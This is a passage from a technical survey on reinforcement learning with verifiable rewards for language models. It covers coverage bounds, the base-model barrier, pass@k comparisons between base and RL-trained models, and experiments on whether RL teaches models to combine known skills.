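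Their theorem says that, in the worst case, a learner must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw at least about

min(C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2))

responses, where d is the number of features. The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response, to which the base model gives a low probability. A policy produces this response often only if its weights point in almost exactly the right direction. The learner can search through directions, whose number grows exponentially with d, or it can draw about C responses from the base model until the hidden one appears.

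This limit applies to the computation needed by every method that reaches responses by sampling, not to the number of rewards needed. Online DPO, which samples from its current policy without seeking novelty, can need about as many rewards as the coverage coefficient, up to the cap of e^(1/β). A variant called XPO adds an exploration bonus, and the number of rewards it needs doesn't depend on coverage, but nobody knows how to compute its updates efficiently in general.

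Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of responses from the base model and requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ enough from those it has already scored. The number of rewards it requests depends on d and the desired accuracy, but the number of draws still grows with C. This helps most when checking takes a lot of time or money, as it can with human graders or formal proofs, and saves little when a program can check answers quickly.

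### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study problems that each have exactly one correct response, a sequence of N tokens from a vocabulary of k. The features are again fixed, and all problems share one set of weights. They assume that some setting of these weights scores every correct next token above all alternatives by a margin γ when the preceding tokens are correct. The reward is 1 for the correct sequence and 0 for anything else.

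On problems where the base model's pass rate is at least α, a form of policy gradient reduces the error to ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward checks, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each success works like a labelled example. This kind of learner needs about 1/γ² corrections, and each one takes up to about 1/α attempts.

To bound the average error over all problems, they introduce the likelihood quantile Q(ε), the largest α such that at most a share ε of problems have a pass rate below α. Suppose 95% of problems have a pass rate of 0.01 and 5% have a pass rate of 0.000001. Then Q(0.10) is 0.01 and Q(0.04) is 0.000001. The number of checks grows with 1/Q(ε), so reaching an average error of 10% takes on the order of 100/γ² checks, while reaching 4% takes on the order of 1,000,000/γ².

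Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that, for some base models, no method that sees only the final reward can do substantially better. These base models have a reasonable pass rate on most problems but are no better than uniform guessing on the rest, where the pass rate is k^−N. The number of rewards grows because a failed attempt on one of those problems rules out only one of k^N sequences. SpannerSampling avoids this growth in its own setting because Foster and colleagues assume that differences in reward are a linear function of the features, so the reward for one response gives information about others.

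The barrier largely disappears if a verifier checks every token as the model writes it. A response that requires six choices, each correct with probability 0.1, succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the model learns immediately whether each choice was right and can retry it, it needs an average of 60 attempts at individual choices. For a response of N tokens with k options each, the worst-case number of checks falls from the order of k^N to the order of N × k. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove this by assuming that the checks are always accurate, and they leave open how to learn such a verifier. Foster and colleagues obtain a similar reduction by exploring from partial responses, under an extra assumption about the form of the best policy.

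Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compare Qwen3-8B-Base with the post-trained Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems. Post-training raised the likelihood quantile over most of its range, but both models had an estimated quantile of zero at the hardest end. They take this as a sign that post-training did not extend the model's support. However, they drew only 64 responses per problem, too few to distinguish a problem at the barrier from one that the model solves once in a hundred attempts.

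### How pretraining produces coverage

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the stage before RL. Its principle is that training a model to predict text also gives it coverage of good responses. According to Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, the paper studies a coverage profile, the share of problems whose correct response has a probability below each threshold. This profile determines the success rate of best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

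A low pretraining loss limits the share of responses in the data that the model can consider very unlikely. Pretraining minimises the average of −ln π(y) over these responses, and a response with a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8. If the average is 1.4, at most about 10% of the responses can be that rare or rarer. This guarantee weakens for long responses, because the loss adds up over tokens. *The Coverage Principle* shows that ordinary gradient training with a constant step size needs data in proportion to response length, and that adaptive step sizes can remove this dependence.

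Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu derive a related guarantee in their own setting. After training on n examples with a constant step size, the likelihood quantile is at least about e^(−A/n), where A grows with the response length and with 1/(γ²ε). Doubling the number of examples raises this lower bound to its square root, for example from 0.000001 to 0.001. Twice as much relevant pretraining data could therefore reduce the compute RL needs by a factor of a thousand.

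The worst case is much less encouraging. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) examples, there are data distributions for which no pretraining method achieves a quantile better than uniform guessing. With many more examples than that, pretraining alone reduces the error to about ε. RL with outcome rewards is therefore almost useless in this worst case, because the base model either already solves a problem or has no realistic chance of finding the answer. Real models generally differ in that they have intermediate pass rates on many problems, and those are the problems where RL makes progress.

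### Losing coverage during training

A model that starts with good coverage may lose it during training. Wu and colleagues analyse an ideal reweighting that raises the probability of every correct response to a problem by the same factor, so pass@k cannot fall at any k. Huang and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient steps do not guarantee this.

Their theorem concerns REINFORCE on a single prompt, with exact gradients and a separate score for each response. The base model gives the best responses a total probability of at least 1/6. But for some reward functions, the expected reward rises while the probability of the best responses falls to an exponentially small value. Sampling noise and interference between problems can't cause this failure, because the gradients are exact and there is only one prompt. To come within ε of the maximum reward, training must first pass through a policy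 whose coverage coefficient is about e^(c/√ε), for some constant c. The number of steps grows at least in proportion to that coefficient. With 17 draws, best-of-N sampling from the same base model would have at least a 95% chance of including a best response.

A small example shows how the best response can lose probability. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6, a second response has reward 0.9 and probability 0.6, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many responses with reward 0. The average reward is 0.71. A gradient step changes each response's score in proportion to its probability times its reward above the average. This product is 0.049 for the best response and 0.116 for the second. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the best response is less likely than before. The loss in this example is small, but the theorem shows that the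 loss can be exponential.

The effect requires rewards between 0 and 1. On a single problem with a binary reward, the expected reward is the pass rate, so one cannot rise while the other falls. In RLVR, a loss of coverage must therefore come from partial credit, noisy gradients or training on other problems that share the same parameters. A mild case occurred in the key-and-hammer experiments, where training made the rare correct switch even rarer.

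A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy pulls the model back only after most of the coverage is lost. Huang and colleagues instead propose resetting the reference, so that the penalty applies to distance from a recent version of the model. Each stage then makes a small, well-controlled improvement. If every stage comes close enough to its target, the model keeps producing best responses at least half as often as the base model did on most problems. For linear policies like those above, the required number of steps grows only in proportion to the average of 1/p.

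### Where transfer could escape these limits

The limits apply to different costs and different methods.

| Result | What it concerns | Methods | Can one problem affect another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, support theorem | Which responses RL can ever reach | On-policy gradient methods | No, the proof follows one response |
| Foster and colleagues | Responses drawn, hence computation | Any method that samples responses | Weights are shared, but the proof uses one prompt |
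| Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu | Reward checks | Any method using only final rewards | Yes, through shared weights |
| Huang and colleagues | Gradient steps | REINFORCE without reference resets | No, there is one prompt |
| *The Coverage Principle* | Coverage gained in pretraining | Likelihood training | Yes, through a shared model |

Transfer from other problems cannot help if a fixed rule excludes every correct response. But it could get around the bound of Foster and colleagues. In their proof, the hidden response becomes easy to sample once the weights point in the right direction, but the learner can get information about that direction only from a single prompt. If other prompts depend on the same weights, the learner might find the direction from problems it can already solve.

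But shared weights alone are not enough, because the barrier of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu holds even with them. In the worst case, the hard problems use features that the solvable ones lack. Their synthetic experiment comes close to this case, with 32 clusters of problems and responses of 128 tokens. On four clusters, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10^−12. Policy gradient with outcome rewards improved none of the four in 4,000 steps of 1,024 samples, while checks on every token improved their average. The inputs in different clusters pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, so most of what the model learned on one cluster could not help on another.

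A simplified linear model with two possible responses per problem, one right and one wrong, shows why overlap matters. Suppose problem B has a pass rate of 0.0001% and several solvable problems have pass rates of 1%. The solvable problems share no features with each other, but each has an overlap of 0.3 with B, where 1 would mean identical features. Training one solvable problem to a pass rate of 99% raises its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 9.2, and raises those of B by 0.3 × 9.2, or about 2.8. This brings the pass rate of B to about 0.0016%. Training on four such problems brings it to nearly 6%, and training on ten brings it to almost 100%, without any rollouts on B. With an overlap of zero, the pass rate of B would stay at 0.0001%, and with a negative overlap it would fall.

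All these linear analyses keep the features fixed, while RL on a real network can change them. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that post-training behaves approximately as if the features were frozen. To the extent this is true, pretraining has already determined how much training on one problem can help with another.

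## Do RL-trained models solve problems their base models cannot?

In theory, training a model on problems it can solve can enable it to solve one it previously couldn't. Yue and colleagues looked for signs of this in existing RL-trained models by comparing each one with its base model at large k. They found almost none and concluded that current RLVR mainly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve. Other researchers have since disputed how much this comparison can show.

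### Base models catch up at large k

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion as base models. Most of the RL versions came from a project that trained them with GRPO on school and competition problems. The researchers added Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which had strong AIME results. They also tested two programming models and one that answers mathematical questions about images. They sampled base and trained models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, gave both the same prompt without worked examples, and in most tests allowed up to 16,384 tokens per response.

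The trained models scored higher at k = 1. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then generally overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL version at k = 128. The two trained models with strong AIME results started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but fell behind as k increased.

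The RL-trained models solved almost no problems that their base models missed. On AIME 2024, a seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved four that the trained model missed and missed one that the trained model solved. These results are stronger evidence that RL did not expand the set of problems a model can solve than that RL shrank it. Even if the two models had been equally likely to solve each of the four AIME problems on which they differed, one or the other would have solved all four an eighth of the time.

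Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested the model on 821 others.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
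| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on test problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, and pass@256 on the test problems fell by more than 4 points. At 128 problems per step, the full run went through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times, so much of the drop in pass@256 may come from overfitting the small training set.

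Shrinkage was not universal either. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, three finished slightly above the base model at k = 256 on the Omni-MATH test problems, and all six did on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The largest lead on the Omni-MATH test was 0.6 points, or about five problems, so these runs show a near tie at k = 256. On the Omni-MATH test problems, the base model's pass@256 was also more than 40 points higher than any trained model's pass@1. Even if RL only makes models more reliable on problems the base model can already solve, it still has a lot of room to raise pass@1.

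### Could the base model have written the same solutions?

Two models can solve the same problems in different ways. To compare the solutions themselves, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which expresses how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. For a response of T tokens to a problem x, the base model's perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log π_base(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})).

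For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues drew 16 responses from a seven-billion-parameter base model and 16 from its RL version, then measured the base model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is lower when the model finds the text more likely. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 2 means the average token had a probability of one half. The base model's perplexity on the RL responses fell in the lower part of the range for its own responses. They took this as evidence that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's reasoning.

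However, the average can hide a rare step that the solution depends on. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a probability of one in a million under the base model, that token makes the response a million times rarer but raises its perplexity by only about 1.4%. The test therefore shows that the trained model's tokens are, on average, ordinary for the base model, but not how often the base model would reach the same solution. It also covers only two problems.

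Reading the solutions gives more direct evidence. Yue and colleagues checked the problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its rollouts, where correct answers are most likely to be lucky. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of reasoning. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with valid reasoning. They repeated the check on the 18 of 30 AIME 2024 problems that remained after they removed those the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model had valid reasoning for five of six hard problems (a seventh was ambiguous), and the trained model for four of six. These checks show that the base model can reach valid solutions at those sampling budgets, though the AIME sample is very small.

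Pass@k curves can also show when training expands the set of problems a model can solve. DeepSeek produced the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's curve stays well above the base model's at every k tested, so the benchmark does not make all curves converge. But this doesn't show that RL can't produce the same expansion, because the distilled model was trained on solutions that a stronger model had already found.

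### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k is a poor measure of reasoning because it counts correct answers reached through faulty arguments. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a rollout as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning before the answer) are correct. It uses the usual pass@k estimator, with c as the number of rollouts that meet both conditions.

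Under ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B again caught up with the RL-trained DAPO-Qwen-32B. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. By this stricter standard, RL expanded what the model could solve in 1,024 attempts, at least on these 60 problems.

The result depends on the judge. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter language model judge each one several times. They compared three rules, which accepted a solution if at least one, most or all of the verdicts were favourable, and checked some of the hardest cases themselves. If the judge sometimes accepts bad reasoning, this probably helps the base model at large K, because the base model gets many answers right by luck and the judge has more chances to accept one of them. A greater concern is that the judge may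 reject sound but untidy solutions, since Wen and colleagues require the reasoning to be complete as well as accurate. This would penalise a base model that has never learned to write its solutions out neatly.

Lucky guesses also cannot explain all of the original results, since base models caught up with trained models on programming problems too. On Minerva, where answers are often too complex to guess, Wen and colleagues found no advantage for the trained model even under CoT-Pass@K. They suggest that its training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers didn't carry over to physics. The advantage was slight on MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition set.

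They also offer a theorem to explain why rewarding answers improves reasoning. Let q be the probability that the reasoning is correct, α the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, and β the chance after flawed reasoning. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

correct reasoning: (1 − q)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −q(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, training favours correct reasoning. With q = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the two averages are about 1.87 and −0.21.

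The theorem assumes that rewards vary within the group, so it doesn't apply to a problem with no successes. It also doesn't explain why lucky answers should become a smaller share of right answers. In the example, half of the right answers are lucky and earn the same reward as the others, so an ideal reweighting of responses to this one problem would leave the share at one half. Yet Wen and colleagues saw the share of right answers with valid reasoning rise from the first steps of training. Transfer is a likely reason, since a sound method helps on many problems and a lucky guess helps on only one. But the improvement was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

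### A few decisions in every hundred tokens

If a base model assigns high probability to the text its trained version produces, the gain in accuracy may come from a small number of token choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this by generating responses with both models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. At every position in a response, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If the tokens matched, they sampled the next token from the base model. If not, they took the next token from the trained model.

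The trained model wrote only about 4% of the tokens, but pass@1 reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% interval: 77% to 109%). That is still about 250 tokens per response, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The joint responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Most of the replacements that Zhang and colleagues examined were ordinary changes of wording, so the number of decisions that matter may be far smaller than 250.

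One AIME problem asks for the number of pairs of integers that satisfy an equation. The solutions form two families, with 51 and 67 members, and one pair belongs to both. The base model could factor the equation and find the families, but it failed all 16 attempts because it never checked for overlap. The trained model solved the problem in 15 of 16 attempts. In one response written jointly by the two models, the trained model supplied the word "Wait" just after the total of 118, and the base model then wrote most of the check and arrived at 117. Training apparently taught the model when to do a check that the base model could already do.

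Copying the trained model's habits was much less effective than copying its token choices. Making the base model begin every response with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain, but forcing "Wait" after certain formulas lowered pass@1 from 10.0% to 4.5%. The base model's uncertainty predicted well where the two models would differ most, but not which token to choose there.

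A separate run with more samples compared the three ways of generating responses at larger k.

| k | Base model | RL-trained model | Joint responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The first two columns repeat the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. The trained model leads clearly up to k = 64 and ties with the base model at k = 256. The joint responses keep nearly all of the trained model's accuracy without falling back to the base model's level at large k. At k = 256, their lead over the trained model has a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0 points. Their lead over the base model is less certain, with an interval from −0.3 to 10.7. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response gave no such benefit. The narrowing at large k therefore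 seems partly separable from what the model learned, and a trained model's own pass@k can understate the value of its decisions. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that RL created solutions unavailable to the base model, since the joint method draws on both models.

They also show how selection can exaggerate such results. On eight problems, both models had failed all 16 attempts, but the joint method had succeeded at least once. Its success rate on these problems was 9.4% in the original attempts and 3.6% when they drew 256 samples. They had picked the problems because the method succeeded on them, so luck inflated the first figure. They therefore did not count the eight problems as evidence that the joint method goes beyond the trained model.

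### Sharpening without training

If RL only concentrates probability on responses that the base model already favours, better sampling from the base model might achieve the same result. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by sampling each whole response y with probability proportional to π_base(y)^α, with α > 1, which makes likely responses even more likely.

This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose an opening A has probability 0.4 and leads to a single response, while an opening B has probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely ones. With α = 4, the response that begins with A has a weight of 0.4^4, or 0.0256, and the other ten have a combined weight of about 0.00013. The sampler chooses A more than 99% of the time. Sampling at the corresponding temperature of 0.25 weighs only the probabilities of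 the openings, so it chooses B about 84% of the time.

Nobody can compute these weights for every possible response, so Karan and Du used Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method repeatedly proposes a rewrite of part of a draft and accepts or rejects it by a rule that produces the desired probabilities in the long run. They reported results close to GRPO's on MATH-500, which would mean that most of GRPO's accuracy gain on that benchmark was available without further training.

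Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce this near match with their own models. On MATH-500, the method raised pass@1 by 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models, which was 18% to 27% of the gain from RL. It did not consistently help on AIME, where the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. All methods were limited to 8,192 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also cite later work in which drawing several responses and keeping the best recovered most of the method's gains.

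Success with this method would be strong evidence for sharpening, but failure is only weak evidence for expansion. The method favours responses that are likely under the base model, whether or not they are correct. RLVR also has a verifier, so it can raise the probability of correct responses that are unlikely under the base model, which still counts as sharpening in the sense used in the RLVR dispute.

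### Longer and larger training runs

Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for a prolonged period. According to Wen and colleagues, the NVIDIA team suspected that earlier studies had covered a single subject and ended before real exploration could begin. The team reported tasks that the base model never solved, however many times they sampled it, but that the trained model solved every time.

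The trained model's perfect score is unlikely to be luck, but the base model may only have needed more attempts. A model of the same size needed only that on the dice problems of Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *ProRL*. Even so, going from very rare to certain success is a large practical gain. *ProRL* also reports some losses in pass@k, so prolonged training did not eliminate the narrowing.

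*ProRL* trained on varied tasks, while the Omni-MATH run repeated the same 2,000 problems, so the run's decline over 450 steps does not refute *ProRL*. Yue and colleagues also tried 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8, and pass@k improved slightly at large k. However, they stopped that run after 220 steps, so some of the improvement might be due to less time for narrowing. They left open whether RL on a larger scale could surpass the base model.

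In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to a much larger base model, with a trillion parameters. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* proposes the reverse order, in which the narrowing comes first.

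The early rise is an expansion at a budget of 1,024, but its cause is uncertain. Tang and colleagues say that their base model rarely wrote out step-by-step solutions. Training rewarded a required format as well as correct answers, and the response limit grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens over the first stage. Some of the newly solved problems may have needed only a properly finished answer or a longer response.

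The levelling off could also mean that the benchmark was running out of unsolved problems. After the first stage of RL, the model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 was already 89.1%, which left little room for pass@1024 to improve. Tang and colleagues describe the early phase as unlocking dormant abilities, and they maintain that RL cannot supply mathematical concepts missing from pretraining. They and Yue and colleagues both believe that pretraining sets the limit, but Tang and colleagues find that 1,024 samples from the base model do not show where that limit is.

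### Test conditions that change the result

Sampling settings explain only part of the narrowing. RL usually makes a model's responses less varied, which lowers pass@k at large k. Yue and colleagues therefore raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on their trained model and got the best pass@256 at 0.6, the value they had used from the start.

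The prompt can matter as much as the temperature. The forced "Alright" opening raised the base model's pass@16 on AIME from 30% to 35% without any training. A problem unsolved under one prompt may be solvable under another, so training that only taught the model a better opening would look like a small expansion in what it can solve. A tight length limit probably makes any expansion look smaller, because the trained model's responses were about twice as long as the base model's and are more likely to hit the limit.

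Contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data, can bias the comparison in either direction. If a base model saw a benchmark during pretraining, it may recall an answer after a few tries, which raises its pass@k and hides any expansion in what the model can solve after RL. Wen and colleagues raise this possibility for MATH-500 and AMC23. They give more weight to AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended and where the trained model's lead under CoT-Pass@K was especially clear. If the test problems are in the RL data instead, the trained model gains an unfair advantage, so Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates of AIME 2022 and 2023 problems from their RL data. Experiments that teach a model invented skills avoid both problems, because the researchers control everything it has seen.

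### What frontier results would need to show

If an RL-trained frontier model solves a research problem that no earlier model could, RL may not be the reason, because its base model may also be far stronger than earlier ones. To show that RL made the difference, a laboratory would have to publish the base model's pass@k on the same problems, with the same tools and response limit and a comparable number of attempts. This is difficult for research problems because checking each attempt can take a lot of work, and a low pass rate takes many attempts to detect.

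Two comparisons use models closer to the frontier than those in the small-model experiments. In their NeurIPS slides, Yue and colleagues describe a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a model that the company Mistral released in June 2025 and trained purely with RLVR. They report that their conclusion still held for this model, whose reasoning they considered near the frontier at the time. They also state the conclusion more cautiously than in the paper, saying that current RLVR "rarely" expands what a model can solve. *Ring-Zero*, the other comparison, suggests an early expansion in what the model can solve. However, Tang and colleagues tested their trillion-parameter model on competition problems with known answers, so it remains unclear what RL contributes to research-level results.

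## Can RL combine known skills into new ones?

A model may know every step of a solution and still never write the whole thing. If RL can teach it to combine the steps, it can solve problems it could not solve before, even if it learns no new facts. Testing this requires knowing which steps the model had learned before RL. People outside the developer don't know this for commercial models and most open ones, because the training text is not public.

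Researchers therefore invent tasks that no pretraining text contains, teach a model the parts, and withhold the combinations. These tasks are less realistic because they divide cleanly into parts, while a mathematics problem can often be divided in several ways or in no obvious way.

### Practising single functions and practising pairs

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes adjacent repeated letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in that order turns "hello" into "helo" and then "oleh". The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions by supervised training. They gave it the definitions while it generated worked solutions, then removed the definitions before training it on the correct solutions, so it had to learn what each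 name meant. The resulting model is the base model for their RL experiments.

They then split the functions into two sets, ran RL on one set and tested the model on combinations of functions from the other. The model knew all the functions in the test but had never practised combining them. In some runs it practised only single functions, while in others it practised pairs, in which one function is applied to the output of another.

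| Nested functions in the test problem | RL on single functions only | RL that included pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 25% | about 64% |
| 3 | near zero | about 30% |
| 4 | near zero | about 15% |
| 5 | near zero | about 4% |

Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%. If errors on separate functions were independent, accuracy would be 81% on nested pairs and 73% on triples. The actual results were far lower, so errors on single functions cannot explain most of the failures. Training on pairs did help with functions nested more deeply than any in RL training.

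Yuan and colleagues used another language model to classify the errors on three-function problems. Before RL on two-function problems, more than half of the responses ignored the nesting, and over 35% misread its structure. Afterwards, no response ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes within a single function. The supervised stage may have contributed to the original failure, since each of its roughly 116,000 examples involved only one function.

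Experiments on data structures show the same imbalance. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but did little for sequences, while training on sequences generally improved both. The gap was widest when a problem split into branches whose results the model had to merge later. On these problems, every model could do the single operations almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the model trained only on single operations soon fell to near zero as problems grew.

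Learning to combine skills on one task can also help on another. Yuan and colleagues tested their models on Countdown, where the player combines given integers to reach a target. On puzzles with three integers, a model that had learned basic Countdown skills through supervised training scored about 17%. The score rose to about 20% with RL on single string functions, and to 35% with RL that included nested string functions. A model with the same string training but no Countdown training failed completely. In the preprint, Yuan and colleagues say the model had never trained on combined Countdown problems, but in the ICLR 2026 version they say only that it had never trained on them with RL. The narrower claim is easier to defend because even the smallest Countdown puzzle combines two numbers.

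### How separate steps merge into one

The string experiments show that RL improves a model's ability to combine skills, but they don't show how the new procedure forms. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task in which they could check every step. The task uses a grammar of 20 letters, and each rule allows one letter to expand into a short string, or that string to contract back into the letter. They pretrained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of single expansions and contractions. In RL, the model received a word and a target letter and had to contract the word to the target.

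Suppose the rules are a → qs, q → nd and s → iq, the word is "ndiq" and the target is "a". One contraction at a time, the solution is:

1. ndiq → qiq, because nd contracts to q.
2. qiq → qs, because iq contracts to s.
3. qs → a.

The model can shorten this solution in two ways. Steps 1 and 2 affect separate parts of the word, so it can do both at once and write ndiq → qs, which the researchers call a parallel contraction. Step 3 depends on step 2, but the model can still merge them and write qiq → a, a macro contraction. Either contraction cuts the solution from three lines to two, and the pretraining data contained no lines of either kind.

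The harder problems required such shortcuts because a solution in single steps did not fit within the 256-token limit. The pretrained model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups within 1,024 attempts, while the RL-trained model solved problems in both groups within 16. RL first made the single contractions more reliable. Merged contractions appeared later, and the model then settled on a set of them that it reused.

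This is expansion at a budget of 1,024 attempts, but the result also depends on the length limit. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of the same problems one step at a time. The reward checks only that each line starts from the previous result and that the last line is the target, so a rewrite that breaks the rules can still be rewarded. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore classified every rewrite as valid or invalid.

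They repeated the test on logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with four billion parameters. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. B ⊕ B is therefore always false, and A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) simplifies to A. They used supervised training to teach the model to do this in two steps, one gate at a time, with unfamiliar tokens in place of the usual gate names. They then trained it with RL under a limit of 128 tokens.

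The supervised model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the limit, but rarely solved the longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts each. These counts include only solutions in which every step was valid, and all of those solutions used at least one merged step.

| Shortcut, for any expressions X and Y | Needed during RL? | Correct uses on test circuits |
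|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y ⊕ not-Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not have memorised the shortcuts as fixed strings. It also extended them to a case that RL had never required, where part of the expression again reduces to a constant. The model never found the last shortcut, which uses a different idea. However, Qwen3-4B's pretraining data may have included Boolean algebra, so the unfamiliar gate names reduce but do not eliminate the uncertainty about what the model already knew.

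### Why copying successes works less well

Both teams compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, which samples rollouts, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes. Yuan and colleagues applied it repeatedly to the same kind of two-function problems. It reached 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on triples, compared with 64% and 27% for RL. In the grammar, rejection fine-tuning improved quickly and then levelled off. It produced many merged contractions, but most were invalid.

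Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by what each method does with a bad step that happens to appear in a successful rollout. Suppose n of the G rollouts in a GRPO group succeed, and the bad step appears in k⁺ successes and k⁻ failures. The advantages of the rollouts that contain it add up to

√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)).

The bracket is the fraction of successes that contain the step minus the fraction of failures that contain it. If two of four rollouts succeed, and the step appears in one success and both failures, the total is 2 × (1/2 − 1) = −1, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the two successes, one of which contains the step, so it trains the model to imitate the step.

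This argument treats the step in isolation and leaves out details such as GRPO's limits on step size. With unlimited fresh samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction, so the difference comes from training repeatedly on finite samples. The grammar experiment is therefore the fairer comparison, because both methods used the same group size, batch size, optimizer and penalty for moving away from the base model. Yuan and colleagues' version collected new rollouts only between rounds of training, while their RL runs collected them continually, which may explain part of the gap they found.

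### Knowing the parts and reaching whole solutions

If a model can do every part, will RL find the combination? Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, separates two quantities that a researcher can measure before RL begins. **Full-solution support** is how readily the model produces a complete correct solution, measured by pass@k at the largest affordable k. **Primitive coverage** is how reliably it performs the parts when told which one to do and given the right input. For a solution with steps 1 to m, it is the success rate of the weakest step:

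c = min(q₁, …, q_m),

where q_j is the probability of performing step j correctly in isolation.

When coverage and support are both high, RL only has to make existing solutions more frequent. When coverage is high but support is low, the model has the parts but does not combine them, and Qu calls the problem composition-limited. When both are low, at least one part is probably missing or unreliable. High support with low coverage suggests a faulty test, since the model may be solving the problem another way.

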